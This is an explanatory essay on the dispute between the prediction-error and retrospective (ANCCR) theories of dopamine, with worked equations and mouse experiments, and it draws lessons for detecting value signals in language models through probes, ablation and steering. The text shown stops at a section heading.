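# What the dopamine prediction-error debate teaches about finding value signals in trained models

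## What is a value signal, and how would anyone recognise one?

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that some nerve cells use to influence others. In mammals, most of the cells that make it are in two clusters in the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and their fibres reach regions involved in movement, motivation and choice. In the 1990s researchers found that brief bursts of activity in these cells resemble a quantity from machine learning, the difference between the reward a learner expected and the reward it got. This view, called the prediction-error account, guided the field for about 25 years. Since 2022 it has had a serious rival, the retrospective account. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, published in The Transmitter, describes this as the view that animals learn by looking back from a significant event to whatever came before it.

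Researchers have begun to look for similar signals in artificial neural networks. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026) reports "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. In both fields, researchers record internal activity, notice that it rises and falls with expected reward, and then have to decide how much to conclude. A value signal is internal activity that represents value and that the system uses as such. It is much harder to find than activity that only lets an outsider predict value.

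### Reward, value and the prediction error

Reward is the number or outcome that counts as good in training or a task, such as a drop of juice or a point for a correct answer. Value is the total future reward expected from the current situation, usually with later rewards counted for less. In a chess game that gives one point only for a win, the reward is zero on every move but the last, while the value rises and falls throughout the game. Value also depends on who is playing, since a strong player can expect more from the same position than a weak one. The player's policy is the rule or network that turns a situation into probabilities of actions.

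In symbols, the value at time t is

V(t) = E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … ]

where r is reward, E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.98, where Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, set it for his simulations, a reward ten steps away counts for about 82% of an immediate one.

A learner does not know V and has to estimate it. It could wait until all the rewards are in and then correct its earlier guesses, but it would have to remember every guess until then. Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait. If the estimates are right, the value now should equal, on average, the reward about to arrive plus the discounted value of the next situation. Any mismatch is the reward prediction error, or TD error:

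δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The learner then moves V(now) a small way in the direction of δ, correcting each guess with a slightly later and better-informed one. The formula doesn't specify what counts as a "situation". That depends on the learner's state representation, which is the way it divides its experience into situations that can each have a value. Much of the dopamine dispute depends on this representation.

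### A worked example

Suppose γ = 1, so a delayed reward is worth as much as an immediate one. A light comes on at times the learner cannot predict, and one unit of reward follows shortly afterwards. We count only the reward that this light signals, so value is zero before the light comes on and returns to zero once the reward is over.

| Case | Error when the light comes on | Error when the reward is due |
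|---|---|---|
| Before learning, reward given | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| After learning, reward given | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, reward withheld | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Reward on 75% of trials, given this time | 0 + 0.75 − 0 = +0.75 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = +0.25 |
| Reward on 75% of trials, withheld this time | 0 + 0.75 − 0 = +0.75 | 0 + 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 |

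In every row the errors add up to the reward the learner actually got. Learning changes only when the surprise falls.

In the simplest version of the algorithm, at least, the prediction error moves back from the reward to the light one step at a time over repeated trials. Suppose there is one waiting step between the two, and the learner corrects half of each error. On the first trial, the whole error of +1 falls on the reward. On the second trial, the waiting step and the reward each get +0.5. On the third, the light gets +0.25, the waiting step +0.5 and the reward +0.25.

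When the reward comes on only 75% of trials, the estimate settles at 0.75, but every trial still produces an error. The error is +0.25 on rewarded trials and −0.75 on unrewarded ones. Rewarded trials are three times as common, so the errors cancel on average.

Kobayashi and Schultz (2014), in *Reward Contexts Extend Dopamine Signals to Unrewarded Stimuli*, tested this case in monkeys. Juice followed its cue on 75% of trials, and the 14 dopamine neurons they recorded fired more when the juice came and less when it did not. With a picture in place of the juice, the neurons still fired more when the picture appeared, but their firing did not clearly drop when it was absent.

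The signs came out right, but the sizes are harder to read. By the arithmetic a disappointment of 0.75 should register three times as strongly as a pleasant surprise of 0.25. Dopamine neurons, however, fire only two to four times a second at rest, and a firing rate cannot go below zero. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, put the range at roughly 270% above the resting rate for positive errors and only 55% below it for negative ones. They worked out what this does to an average over many trials. Suppose reward comes with probability p and the recording shrinks negative errors by a factor d. The average response at the time of reward is then

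p(1 − p) − d·p(1 − p) = (1 − d)·p(1 − p)

With d = 1/6, the figure they used, this gives about 0.21 at p = 0.5, 0.16 at p = 0.75 and zero when the reward is certain. So an experimenter who averages the recordings will find a bump where the true average error is zero. Because the bump is largest when the outcome is least certain, it could easily be mistaken for a signal of uncertainty.

### The 1997 result

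*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), which made the prediction-error account famous, reviewed a decade of recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys and compared them with the TD algorithm. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light appeared to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came just after the light instead, and juice that arrived on schedule no longer produced one. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate fell well below its resting level at the moment the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing in the surroundings marked that moment.

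The first three rows of the table show these responses, which occurred in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. Apple and juice produced similar bursts, but a puff of air to the hand or salt water in the mouth produced none.

Schultz and colleagues had to make an assumption about state representation to get the timing right. Their model could not place the dip if the light had a single value, so they treated the light as starting a series of separate signals, one for each time step since it came on, each with its own adjustable weight. In their simulation, cues came at steps 10 and 20 and the reward at step 60, and with training the error moved from the reward to the earlier cue. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps such a record.

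The assumption matters more than it may seem to. In another experiment they cite, juice that came half a second early or late brought the burst back, but the dip at the usual time appeared only when the juice was late. If the row of signals continues after early juice, the formula predicts a dip at the usual time there too, because the value still drops from 1 to 0 with no reward to offset it. The formula still matches the result if early juice ends the wait, but that is a claim about how the animal divides up its experience, which the algorithm doesn't include.

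The match persuaded so many people mostly because nobody had designed the algorithm to fit dopamine. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* recounts that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought TD methods into psychology in the early 1980s, drawing on what was known of animal behaviour, and that by 1992 programmers had used them to teach a computer backgammon. The same short equation matched the burst at unexpected juice, the shift of that burst to the light, and the timing of the dip.

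It also suggested what the bursts were for. Dopamine fibres reach many places at once, which suits a single number used to adjust many connections. The equation also made sense of an old puzzle called blocking, in which a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. On the TD account, the light already predicts the food in full, so δ is zero and the rat has no error from which to learn about the sound.

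Read Montague recalled to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected the earlier paper seven times before it appeared in 1996. Some later work found a closer match between dopamine responses and the TD error. The 2013 review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which the TD error should be largest in the middle of the sequence, and the dopamine responses closely followed that pattern. Other results did not fit. In an experiment Gershman discusses, the dopamine burst stayed about the same size across cues although the amount of liquid varied roughly tenfold, whereas a plain TD error would have changed with the amount.

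### Looking inside a network, and changing it

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token every layer computes a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand. A physiologist with electrodes records a few dozen neurons out of a great many, but someone studying a network can record every activation, then rerun the same input with one activation changed and see what happens.

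The simplest tool for reading activations is the probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. To look for value, a researcher might record a model's activations partway through many maths problems, note which problems it goes on to solve, and fit the weights that best predict success. The probe must then also predict success on problems that weren't used to fit it.

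A sparse autoencoder needs no such target. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the total size of the f's, so nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Researchers call the directions features and name each one by looking at the texts that activate it. A label such as "likely to succeed" therefore comes from a person's reading of examples, and training doesn't check it.

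Both tools only read a network's activations, without changing them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, show with a simple example why that can mislead. Suppose one part of a layer holds a summary of the world, but later layers take their input only from the other part. A probe on the summary will work very well even though the summary has no effect on what the network does. This is plausible because a linear probe with thousands of activations to draw on can usually find some combination that tracks a simple fact.

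Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the activity that carries it. Ablation sets part of the network's activity to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activity. Li and colleagues take their example from Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they held this neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

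Researchers can also build a steering direction by subtracting one average activation from another. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used 300 artificial conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs and gets +1 or −1 for each attempt. In the first paragraph written after the model had found the rule, they averaged the activations after the word or mark that satisfied the rule and subtracted the average of those before it. Adding the resulting direction to the activations at layer 21 alone of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open language model, made it backtrack less often on maths problems.

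### Why there may be nothing to find

Some reinforcement-learning agents have a value estimate because an engineer built it in. In an actor–critic design, the actor is the policy, and the critic learns to output V by reducing the TD error. The backgammon program TD-Gammon rated positions and chose its moves by those ratings. Researchers don't need a probe to locate the estimate in such systems, although it can be wrong.

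Other agents have no critic. Their training makes actions that led to reward more likely, but doesn't require them to estimate future reward. A language model's basic training, in which it learns to predict the next token, doesn't require this either. Developers usually then train the model on human preferences or on problems with checkable answers. Some methods use a separate value network during this stage, but the finished language model has no dedicated output for V.

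A language model might still form a value estimate. When it continues a worked solution, it has to predict whether "therefore" or "wait, that is wrong" is more likely to come next, and a running estimate of how well the solution is going would help. But a model can perform well without one. A policy only has to pick the better option, which doesn't require an estimate of how good either option is. Adding ten to the value of every option, for example, would not change the choice. Li and colleagues make a similar point about noughts and crosses, where a program could predict every next board perfectly from a table of move sequences without anything one would call a model of the game. Skill at a task therefore doesn't settle whether a language model has a value estimate, and the question is open for each particular model.

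### Four claims

Suppose someone announces that a chess-playing network has a value signal. The announcement could mean any of these, and each asks for more than the one before:

1. Value can be decoded from the network's activity.
2. The network uses the information that the decoder found.
3. What it uses is value, and not something that usually goes along with value.
4. The network pursues a goal.

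A probe that predicts the winner from the activations is enough for decoding, but it may not reveal much, because the side with more pieces usually wins and the pieces can be counted directly from the board. Li and colleagues therefore say that a network has learned a representation only if an equally simple function could not extract the same information directly from the input.

To test whether the network uses the activity that the probe picked out, someone has to alter that activity and see whether the network plays differently. The 1997 paper had evidence of this general kind for dopamine. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for food, and rats will press bars to stimulate the pathways involved. This evidence ties dopamine to learning from reward, but it is too coarse to show that the brief bursts serve as a TD error, because blocking the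 receptors also interferes with everything else dopamine does.

Activity that looks like a value signal might instead track something correlated with value. Even if altering the activity changes the network's play, it might only be a count of pieces. Telling the two apart requires positions where they disagree, such as one where a player is a queen ahead but about to be mated. Confidence, a model's estimate that its current answer or approach will succeed, is even more closely correlated with value. When the reward is one unit for success and zero for failure, value equals the probability of success, as in the 75% case above. The two can differ when the reward for success changes. A 0.375 chance of two units has the same value as a 0.75 chance of one unit, but success is half as likely.

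Dopamine responses are also hard to identify as value signals. When Kobayashi and Schultz mixed juice trials with picture trials, 18 of 33 neurons responded to a large picture that had never been paired with juice, and 14 of 33 responded to a small one. The monkeys showed no preference between either picture and a blank screen. When the pictures were shown in separate blocks, with a different background and no juice spout, the counts fell to 7 of 31 for the large picture and 1 of 31 for the small one, while 25 of 31 neurons still responded to juice. Kobayashi and Schultz conclude that the neurons respond to potential as well as actual reward. That may be right, but someone who had recorded only the mixed trials could have interpreted the same activity as a response to anything that suddenly appears.

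Finally, a network may represent value and use it without having a goal. A network that writes chess commentary needs a good estimate of each side's chances but doesn't try to make either side win. Similarly, a language model writing about a bank robbery has to keep track of whether the robbers will get away. Conversely, an agent trained without a critic can consistently pursue one result without estimating value. Evidence of a goal therefore has to come from what the network does when its usual actions stop leading to the usual result.

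## What reopened the question about dopamine?

An animal can learn that a tone predicts food in two ways. It can work forwards, tracking how often food follows the tone, or backwards, waiting for food and then looking back at what came just before. TD learning works forwards. In December 2022, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, from a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, published in *Science*, that dopamine belongs to a system that works backwards. They set out an algorithm for this kind of learning and ran eleven tests in mice to compare it with the prediction-error account.

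Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who supervised the work, gives an everyday example in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*. Someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant thinks back, identifies the restaurant as the likely cause and avoids it in future. Looking back may also take less work than predicting. Most of what an animal sees and hears is not followed by anything important, and food and illness are rare, so the animal can search its recent memory after each important event instead of keeping a forecast for every sight and sound.

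The laboratory also objected to the way TD models handle time. The usual versions divide the wait between cue and reward into steps, as Schultz and colleagues did in their 1997 simulation. If the steps are short enough for a three-second wait, a wait of several minutes would need hundreds of them. The new algorithm doesn't divide the wait into steps, and in simulations it identified causal relationships in environments whose timescales differed a hundredfold.

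### How ANCCR works

The algorithm computes the adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR, pronounced "anchor"). In *ANCCR*, Navarro writes out the equations behind the laboratory's code. The equations below follow his, in simpler notation.

Each tone leaves a memory trace that fades exponentially, and the traces of repeated tones add up:

E(t) = Σ exp(−(t − tᵢ)/T)

The tᵢ are the times of past tones. T sets how slowly the memory fades and usually depends on the typical interval between rewards. When a reward arrives, the algorithm moves a running average, M(tone at reward), a little way towards the current strength of the tone's trace. A separate average, M(tone), follows the trace at all times. The difference between them shows whether the tone comes before rewards more often than chance would allow:

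PRC = M(tone at reward) − M(tone)

PRC stands for predecessor representation contingency. Suppose a tone sounds at random moments, once a minute on average, and a reward follows three seconds after each tone. If T is 60 seconds, the trace averages 1 over the whole session. At the moment of reward, the latest tone contributes exp(−3/60), or 0.95, and earlier tones add another 1 on average. The PRC is therefore 1.95 − 1 = 0.95. A sound unrelated to the rewards would have a PRC of zero.

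An animal that hears the tone needs to know what comes next, and a tone that precedes every reward can still be a poor predictor if it often sounds without one. ANCCR gets the forward association from the backward one with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability round:

SRC = PRC × M(reward) / M(tone)

SRC stands for successor representation contingency. The two can come apart, as they do when the example changes in the following ways and T stays at 60 seconds:

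| Situation | Looking back (PRC) | Looking forward (SRC) |
|---|---|---|
| A reward follows every tone, and a tone precedes every reward | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A reward follows one tone in ten, and a tone precedes every reward | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| A reward follows every tone, and as many rewards again come without a tone | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Rewards stop after learning | 0.95 | falls to 0 |

The last row follows from when the updates happen. M(tone at reward) changes only when a reward arrives, so when rewards stop, the backward association stays where it was. The forward association shrinks because the overall rate of reward, M(reward), goes to zero.

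The net contingency is a weighted sum of the two:

NC = w × SRC + (1 − w) × PRC

Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, set w at 0.5 in their simulations, which makes it a plain average. The algorithm multiplies this by a causal weight, CW, a learned estimate of how much reward the event brings. It then subtracts whatever earlier events already account for:

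ANCCR = NC × CW − Σ (ANCCR of an earlier cause × its recency)

Recency is exp(−gap/T), and the sum includes only earlier events that the algorithm already links to the present one. "Adjusted" in the name refers to this subtraction.

The dopamine response to an event is the sum of its ANCCR values for all outcomes whose causes are worth learning. Jeong and colleagues call these meaningful causal targets. An event becomes a target when its dopamine response plus its innate value passes a threshold. Sugar passes from the start because of its innate value. A tone passes once it is a good enough sign of sugar. The animal then starts to learn what comes before the tone. Dopamine also adjusts the causal weights, which rise after a positive response and fall after a negative one.

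### Why the classic findings fit both accounts

The result of these steps looks much like a prediction error, although none of them subtracts expected reward from received reward. When a reward arrives, it adds 1 to its own memory trace, so its contingency with itself is 1, and an unexpected reward of size 1 produces a dopamine response of 1. Once the algorithm has linked the tone to the reward, it subtracts the tone's ANCCR (0.95) times the tone's recency (also 0.95) from the response to the reward, which leaves about 0.1. Meanwhile, the response to the tone has grown from 0 to 0.95. A recording of this signal would show the burst moving from the reward to the tone, as Schultz and colleagues saw it move from the juice to the light.

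ANCCR needs an extra assumption to explain the dip at a missing reward, because a reward that never comes is not an event that leaves a trace. Floeder and colleagues explain that the laboratory assumes an internal state during the omission, which exists only once the animal has learned that the cue leads to reward. The same subtraction then gives a negative number. So ANCCR also depends on an assumption about what happens inside the animal when nothing happens outside it, although it needs far fewer internal states than a model with a separate state for each time step.

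Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that ANCCR could reproduce many of the other results that had supported the prediction-error account, including blocking and the effects of reward size and probability. It also reproduced conditioned inhibition, in which an animal learns that a cue means an otherwise expected reward will not come, and overexpectation, in which two cues trained separately lose strength after appearing together with only one reward. ANCCR also matched the results of experiments that switched dopamine neurons on or off. These had seemed to be stronger evidence for the prediction-error account because they showed that artificial bursts could undo blocking and that suppressing dopamine at the time of reward could extinguish a learned response.

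ANCCR also fitted two details that the prediction-error account needs additional assumptions to explain. First, dips in dopamine are smaller than bursts, and ANCCR's simulations reproduced this without a floor on firing rates. Second, dopamine neurons respond somewhat to delayed rewards that the animal fully expects. TD theorists usually attribute this response to the animal's uncertainty about the exact delay, but in the example above, ANCCR predicts a response of 0.1 even without uncertainty. With a delay of nine seconds, the response would be about 0.26.

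This shows that the classic experiments could not have distinguished the two accounts. It doesn't show that ANCCR is right, because its designers knew all these results beforehand and had a memory constant, a threshold, a weighting and several learning rates to set. Jeong and colleagues inferred that researchers had tested dopamine only in conditions where both accounts make similar predictions, and they designed new experiments where the predictions differ, often in direction.

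### Random drops of sugar

All eleven tests measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that receives nerve fibres from the ventral tegmental area. Jeong and colleagues chose this region because some of the strongest evidence for the prediction-error account came from there. They gave mice a gene for a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it, and recorded the light through an optical fibre while each mouse sat in front of a spout with its head held still.

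For comparison, they simulated two versions of TD learning. One used the complete serial compound, which is the row of separate signals from the 1997 model. The other used microstimuli, a smaller set of overlapping signals that broaden over time.

The simplest experiment had no cue. Eight mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. On the TD account, the first drops should produce the largest response because the mouse does not expect them, and the response should then shrink slightly as the mouse learns that sugar turns up there. ANCCR predicts that the response will grow, because it depends on the difference between M(reward at reward) and M(reward). Both start near zero in a mouse with no history of sugar, and the difference grows towards 1 with experience.

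The response rose in all eight mice. They licked eagerly from the first drop, which counts against one possible defence of the prediction-error account, that the mice were only gradually discovering how good sugar is. This rise is probably the most telling of the eleven results, because the two accounts differ on the direction of the change and the experiment needs no assumption about how a mouse times a cue. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, again saw responses to reward grow early in training, this time in mice learning about a tone.

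The same recordings allowed a comparison of responses from one drop to the next. A reward that comes sooner than expected should produce a larger prediction error than one that comes late, so TD learning predicts smaller responses after longer waits. ANCCR predicts larger ones, because the baseline reward rate fades during a long wait and less is subtracted from the response. The responses were larger after longer waits, and this held over eight sessions and more than 800 drops. The result would be weak evidence against TD learning if the mice had never learned the average interval, but Jeong and colleagues report that mice learn it within two sessions.

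### Learning, delaying and removing the reward

In the next group of tests, mice heard a tone and received sugar three seconds after it began. Licking before the sugar arrived showed that a mouse expected it. Each comparison used data from seven mice.

The dopamine response to the tone appeared well before the licking. In one mouse, the response was visible on day 4 and the licking began on day 12. On the TD account, dopamine trains the value that drives the licking, so Jeong and colleagues expected the response and the licking to develop together. ANCCR allows for a gap because the animal must first decide that the tone causes sugar and then learn the delay. Burke and colleagues also found this gap. In mice with a minute between trials, the response to the tone emerged after about 36 trials and licking followed 59 trials later. With ten minutes between trials, the response emerged after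 about 4 trials and licking followed about 5 trials later.

The delay before mice start to lick is weaker evidence against TD learning than the rising response to random sugar. TD learning would also produce a delay if a mouse licks only once its value estimate passes a threshold. ANCCR includes such a threshold between association and behaviour, so it is reasonable to allow one in TD learning too.

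Once the mice had learned the task, Jeong and colleagues permanently lengthened the delay between the tone and the reward from three seconds to nine. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. TD learning discounts later rewards, so it predicts a smaller response. ANCCR predicts little change because nine seconds is still short compared with the half minute or so between trials.

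The gap between these predictions depends on the settings. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 is worth 0.73 at three seconds and 0.39 at nine, a drop that should be easy to see. With a factor of 0.98, it falls only from 0.94 to 0.83. In the ANCCR example, with T at 60 seconds, lengthening the delay lowers the PRC from 0.95 to 0.86. But Floeder and colleagues later set T at a fifth of the interval between rewards. In that example T would be 12 seconds, and the PRC would drop from 0.78 to 0.47. The result is therefore evidence against steep discounting and a short memory, but it does less to separate the two theories.

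The longer delay also let Jeong and colleagues look for a dip in dopamine at three seconds, when sugar used to arrive. The prediction-error account predicts a dip while the mouse still expects sugar at the old time. ANCCR predicts none, because the animal updates its record of the delay. They saw no dip, although they did see one in a separate experiment when they withheld the sugar altogether.

They then stopped the sugar but kept playing the tone, a procedure called extinction. In TD learning, the tone's value falls to zero, so the dopamine response should disappear along with the licking. In ANCCR, the backward association survives (last row of the table), so the tone should still produce some dopamine. The dopamine response stayed positive well after the mice had stopped licking. It clearly changed more gradually than the licking did, but the evidence that it changed later fell just short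 of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

Extinction removes the forward association and leaves the backward one. To do the reverse, the researchers kept giving sugar after every tone and added extra sugar between trials. ANCCR predicts that the response to the tone will fall rapidly, because no tone precedes the extra rewards. A TD model that covers only the period from tone to sugar predicts no change. The response fell faster than it had during extinction. However, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* later reported that TD models can explain the effect of extra rewards if they also represent the time between trials.

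In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that either of two tones might bring sugar, then stopped rewarding tone A. Some mice then heard only tone A, and when it brought sugar again they relearned within a few trials. Others also had trials in which tone B still brought sugar. These mice relearned about tone A as slowly as they had first learned, and 40% of them never relearned it. ANCCR predicts this result if rewards without tone A gradually erase the memory that tone A precedes reward. Suppressing dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived after tone B protected the memory, which links dopamine to the updating.

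### Overlapping trials

Most conditioning experiments leave a long gap between trials, but Jeong and colleagues removed it. They played a quarter-second tone at random times, 33 seconds apart on average, and always delivered sugar three seconds after the tone ended. Sometimes a second tone sounded while the mouse was still waiting for the sugar from the first.

In the simulated TD models, the second tone increases the expected wait for sugar from perhaps one second to more than three. Value drops, so the prediction error is negative. ANCCR treats the second tone as another sign of sugar and predicts a positive response, though a smaller one than usual because tones have just become more frequent. In seven mice, the response to the second tone was smaller but still positive.

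This is strong evidence against a single countdown that restarts. A mouse might instead run two countdowns at once. The second tone would then predict a second reward, and the prediction error would be positive. Jeong and colleagues say that TD learning cannot learn the correct structure of this task, but their experiment tested TD learning with a particular state representation.

### Does the signal travel backwards?

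In the simplest TD algorithm, the prediction error moves backwards through the wait step by step. ANCCR has no such movement because it does not divide the wait into steps. Jeong and colleagues compared dopamine early and late in the wait over the first 100 trials. If a bump of activity had moved backwards, dopamine would at first have been higher late in the wait. They found no sign of this, only a growing response to the tone.

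Earlier in 2022, Amo and colleagues had reported the gradual backward shift that TD learning predicts, and Jeong and colleagues discuss possible reasons why their own results differ. The absence of such a shift is also hard to interpret, because some versions of TD learning keep a memory trace that lets a reward directly update the value of much earlier moments.

A better test used two cues in sequence, cue 1 and then cue 2, followed by the sugar. In the TD simulations, the response to cue 2 grows first, because cue 1 can gain value only from the value cue 2 already has. Under ANCCR, both responses should grow together because both cues precede the sugar, and they should separate only later, when the algorithm has learned that cue 1 leads to cue 2. The measured responses grew together and then separated.

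In the final test, Jeong and colleagues made the dopamine neurons of one group of mice sensitive to light and used a laser to suppress them from the start of cue 2 until the sugar arrived. A control group received the laser but had no light-sensitive neurons. If dopamine during this period is the prediction error that teaches the animal about cue 1, the simulations imply that the suppressed mice should learn nothing and that cue 1 should come to produce a strong dip in dopamine. ANCCR predicts slower but largely intact learning. Every mouse in the suppressed group learned the task and developed a positive dopamine response to cue 1.

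This result is harder to dismiss than the missing bump because the experimenters imposed the supposed error signal themselves. The suppression was large, about 0.6 times the size of the response to sugar on the first day. TD learning could still explain the result if cue 1 can gain value from the sugar without going through cue 2, but that model would not include the step-by-step transfer the test was designed to detect.

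### What the tests rule out

In the paper's summary, Jeong and colleagues conclude that dopamine release conveys causal associations, not reward prediction errors. In the discussion, they say more cautiously that TD learning "with conventional state space assumptions" does not explain dopamine release in the accumbens core. They accept that TD learning with some other state representation might fit their data, but object that the freedom to choose one makes the theory unfalsifiable for now. They also expect dopamine release elsewhere in the brain to be inconsistent with TD learning, but they did not test this.

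They also do not reject prediction errors in general. ANCCR learns its averages from errors, by comparing each new value with the old estimate and moving the estimate part of the way toward the new value. The disagreement is about whether dopamine itself carries an error about reward.

The strongest results are the rising response to sugar given at random and the learning that continued despite suppression. The result from lengthening the delay is among the weakest. Together, the eleven tests make it hard to believe that dopamine in this region follows the complete serial compound or microstimulus model. They are much weaker evidence against versions of TD learning that nobody simulated.

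The older evidence needs a different kind of reassessment. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any result on the odds between two theories:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the first theory is true) / P(result if the second is true)

If both theories give a result a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even forty such results leave the odds unchanged. If one theory gives the result a 90% chance and the other only 10%, one such result shifts the odds ninefold. The recordings of dopamine bursts moving from juice to light ruled out the idea that dopamine neurons simply respond to reward whether or not the animal expects it. But the prediction-error account and ANCCR both predict that move, so the recordings barely help decide between them, however many laboratories repeat the experiment.

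## Can the prediction-error account absorb the awkward results, and could anything refute it?

Extra sugar between trials weakened the dopamine response to a tone, which Jeong and colleagues took as evidence against TD learning. Qian, Burrell and colleagues at Harvard have since run a similar experiment with a further control, reported in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They gave some mice extra rewards without warning and others the same rewards after a distinctive smell. The warning made a large difference, which ANCCR does not predict.

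### Extra water, with and without warning

The experiment began with five training sessions for 30 thirsty mice. Odour A came on 40% of trials, and a drop of water followed it three times out of four. Odour B came on 20% of trials and never brought water. On the other 40% nothing happened.

The mice then went through five more sessions in three groups. Six mice carried on as before. Another 11 now also got water on 75% of the formerly empty trials, without an odour first. The other 13 got the same extra water, but after a third odour, C.

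Odour A itself was as good a sign of water as ever. What had changed was how often water came without it. The classical measure of contingency takes this into account:

ΔP = P(water, given A) − P(water, given no A)

In training, ΔP was 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. In the later sessions, 40 of every 60 trials without odour A had a 75% chance of water, so the second term rose to 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5 and ΔP fell to 0.25. Odour C does not affect this calculation, so if ΔP governed learning, both groups with extra water should have lost interest in odour A to the same degree.

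Only the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less and less after odour A (t = −15.39, p < 0.001). By the last session they licked less than the mice that had carried on as before (p = 0.0011) and less than the mice whose extra water was signalled by odour C (p = 0.008). The last two groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.77). Fullness can't explain the drop, because the mice with odour C were drinking just as much. When the unannounced water stopped, licking after odour A recovered immediately.

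Qian and colleagues also recorded calcium signals, which track nerve activity, from dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens. Eight mice received unannounced water and five received announced water. The dopamine response to odour A fell in the first group (t = −13.89) and fell less in the second (t = −6.54), with p < 0.001 for both. The paper's abstract says responses did not change when the extra water was announced. That is right for licking but too strong for dopamine, since the dopamine response fell in both groups. The dopamine comparison also rests on just 13 animals.

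### What a mouse expects between trials

On the TD account, the response to odour A is the jump in value when the odour arrives:

response = γV(just after A) − V(just before A)

The value just after odour A hasn't changed, because water still follows the odour 75% of the time. The response can shrink only if the value just before the odour has risen, so the model must assign a value to the period when nothing is happening. Many TD models have no states for that period, so they set its value to zero and predict no change in the response.

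A simplified calculation shows why a warning matters. It counts only the next event and ignores discounting over the instant when the odour arrives. If the wait between an odour and its water reduces the water's value by a fifth, the value just after odour A is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

| Condition | Value just before odour A | Jump when A arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Extra water without warning | 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.54 | 0.06 |
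| Extra water after odour C | 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.12 |

Unannounced water may arrive at any moment, so it counts at full value. Announced water is always at least one odour and one wait away, so it adds less to the value of the empty period. How much less depends on the discount factor.

They also depend on what the animal knows about time. Qian and colleagues simulated four state representations:

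| What the model tracks between trials | Response to A, unannounced water | Response to A, announced water |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | No change |
| Exact time since the last trial | Falls | Falls by a similar amount |
| Only that the animal is in the apparatus | Falls | Falls less |
| Whether the next trial is probably near | Falls | Falls less |
| *Measured in mice* | *Fell* | *Fell less* |

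The learning rule is the same in every row. A model that tracks time perfectly fails because the extra water comes at the same times in both conditions, so the animal learns nothing new from the odour about when to expect water. The microstimulus model, which Jeong and colleagues had used, also failed because no setting of its parameters could reproduce both the responses to odour A and the shrinking response to expected water.

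Two representations gave the right pattern, but the one that tracks only the apparatus needs steeper discounting than other laboratories have measured. With discounting that steep, cues should produce responses about a tenth the size of those to unexpected water. Qian and colleagues prefer the other, which they call the belief-state model. In it, the animal starts each gap in a "wait" state and later switches to a "pre-transition" state, which lasts until the next odour or drop of water. The animal can't observe the switch, so it keeps a running probability that the switch has happened, and value rises with that probability.

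The mice's behaviour gave the belief-state model some independent support. After odour B, which meant that no water would come for a while, mice in the group with unannounced water stopped licking and gradually started again over the following seconds (p = 0.041, 11 mice). The belief-state model, unlike the apparatus-only model, predicts that recovery. It also predicts a smaller dopamine response to odour A on trials where the mouse was licking hard beforehand. The data from eight mice trended that way but just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

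A modeller who tries several representations and keeps the best will usually find one that fits. A prediction made before the data exist is more convincing than such a fit. The belief-state model makes one such prediction, that the response to odour A should fall further when the gap between odour C and its water is shorter.

### Letting a network find the states

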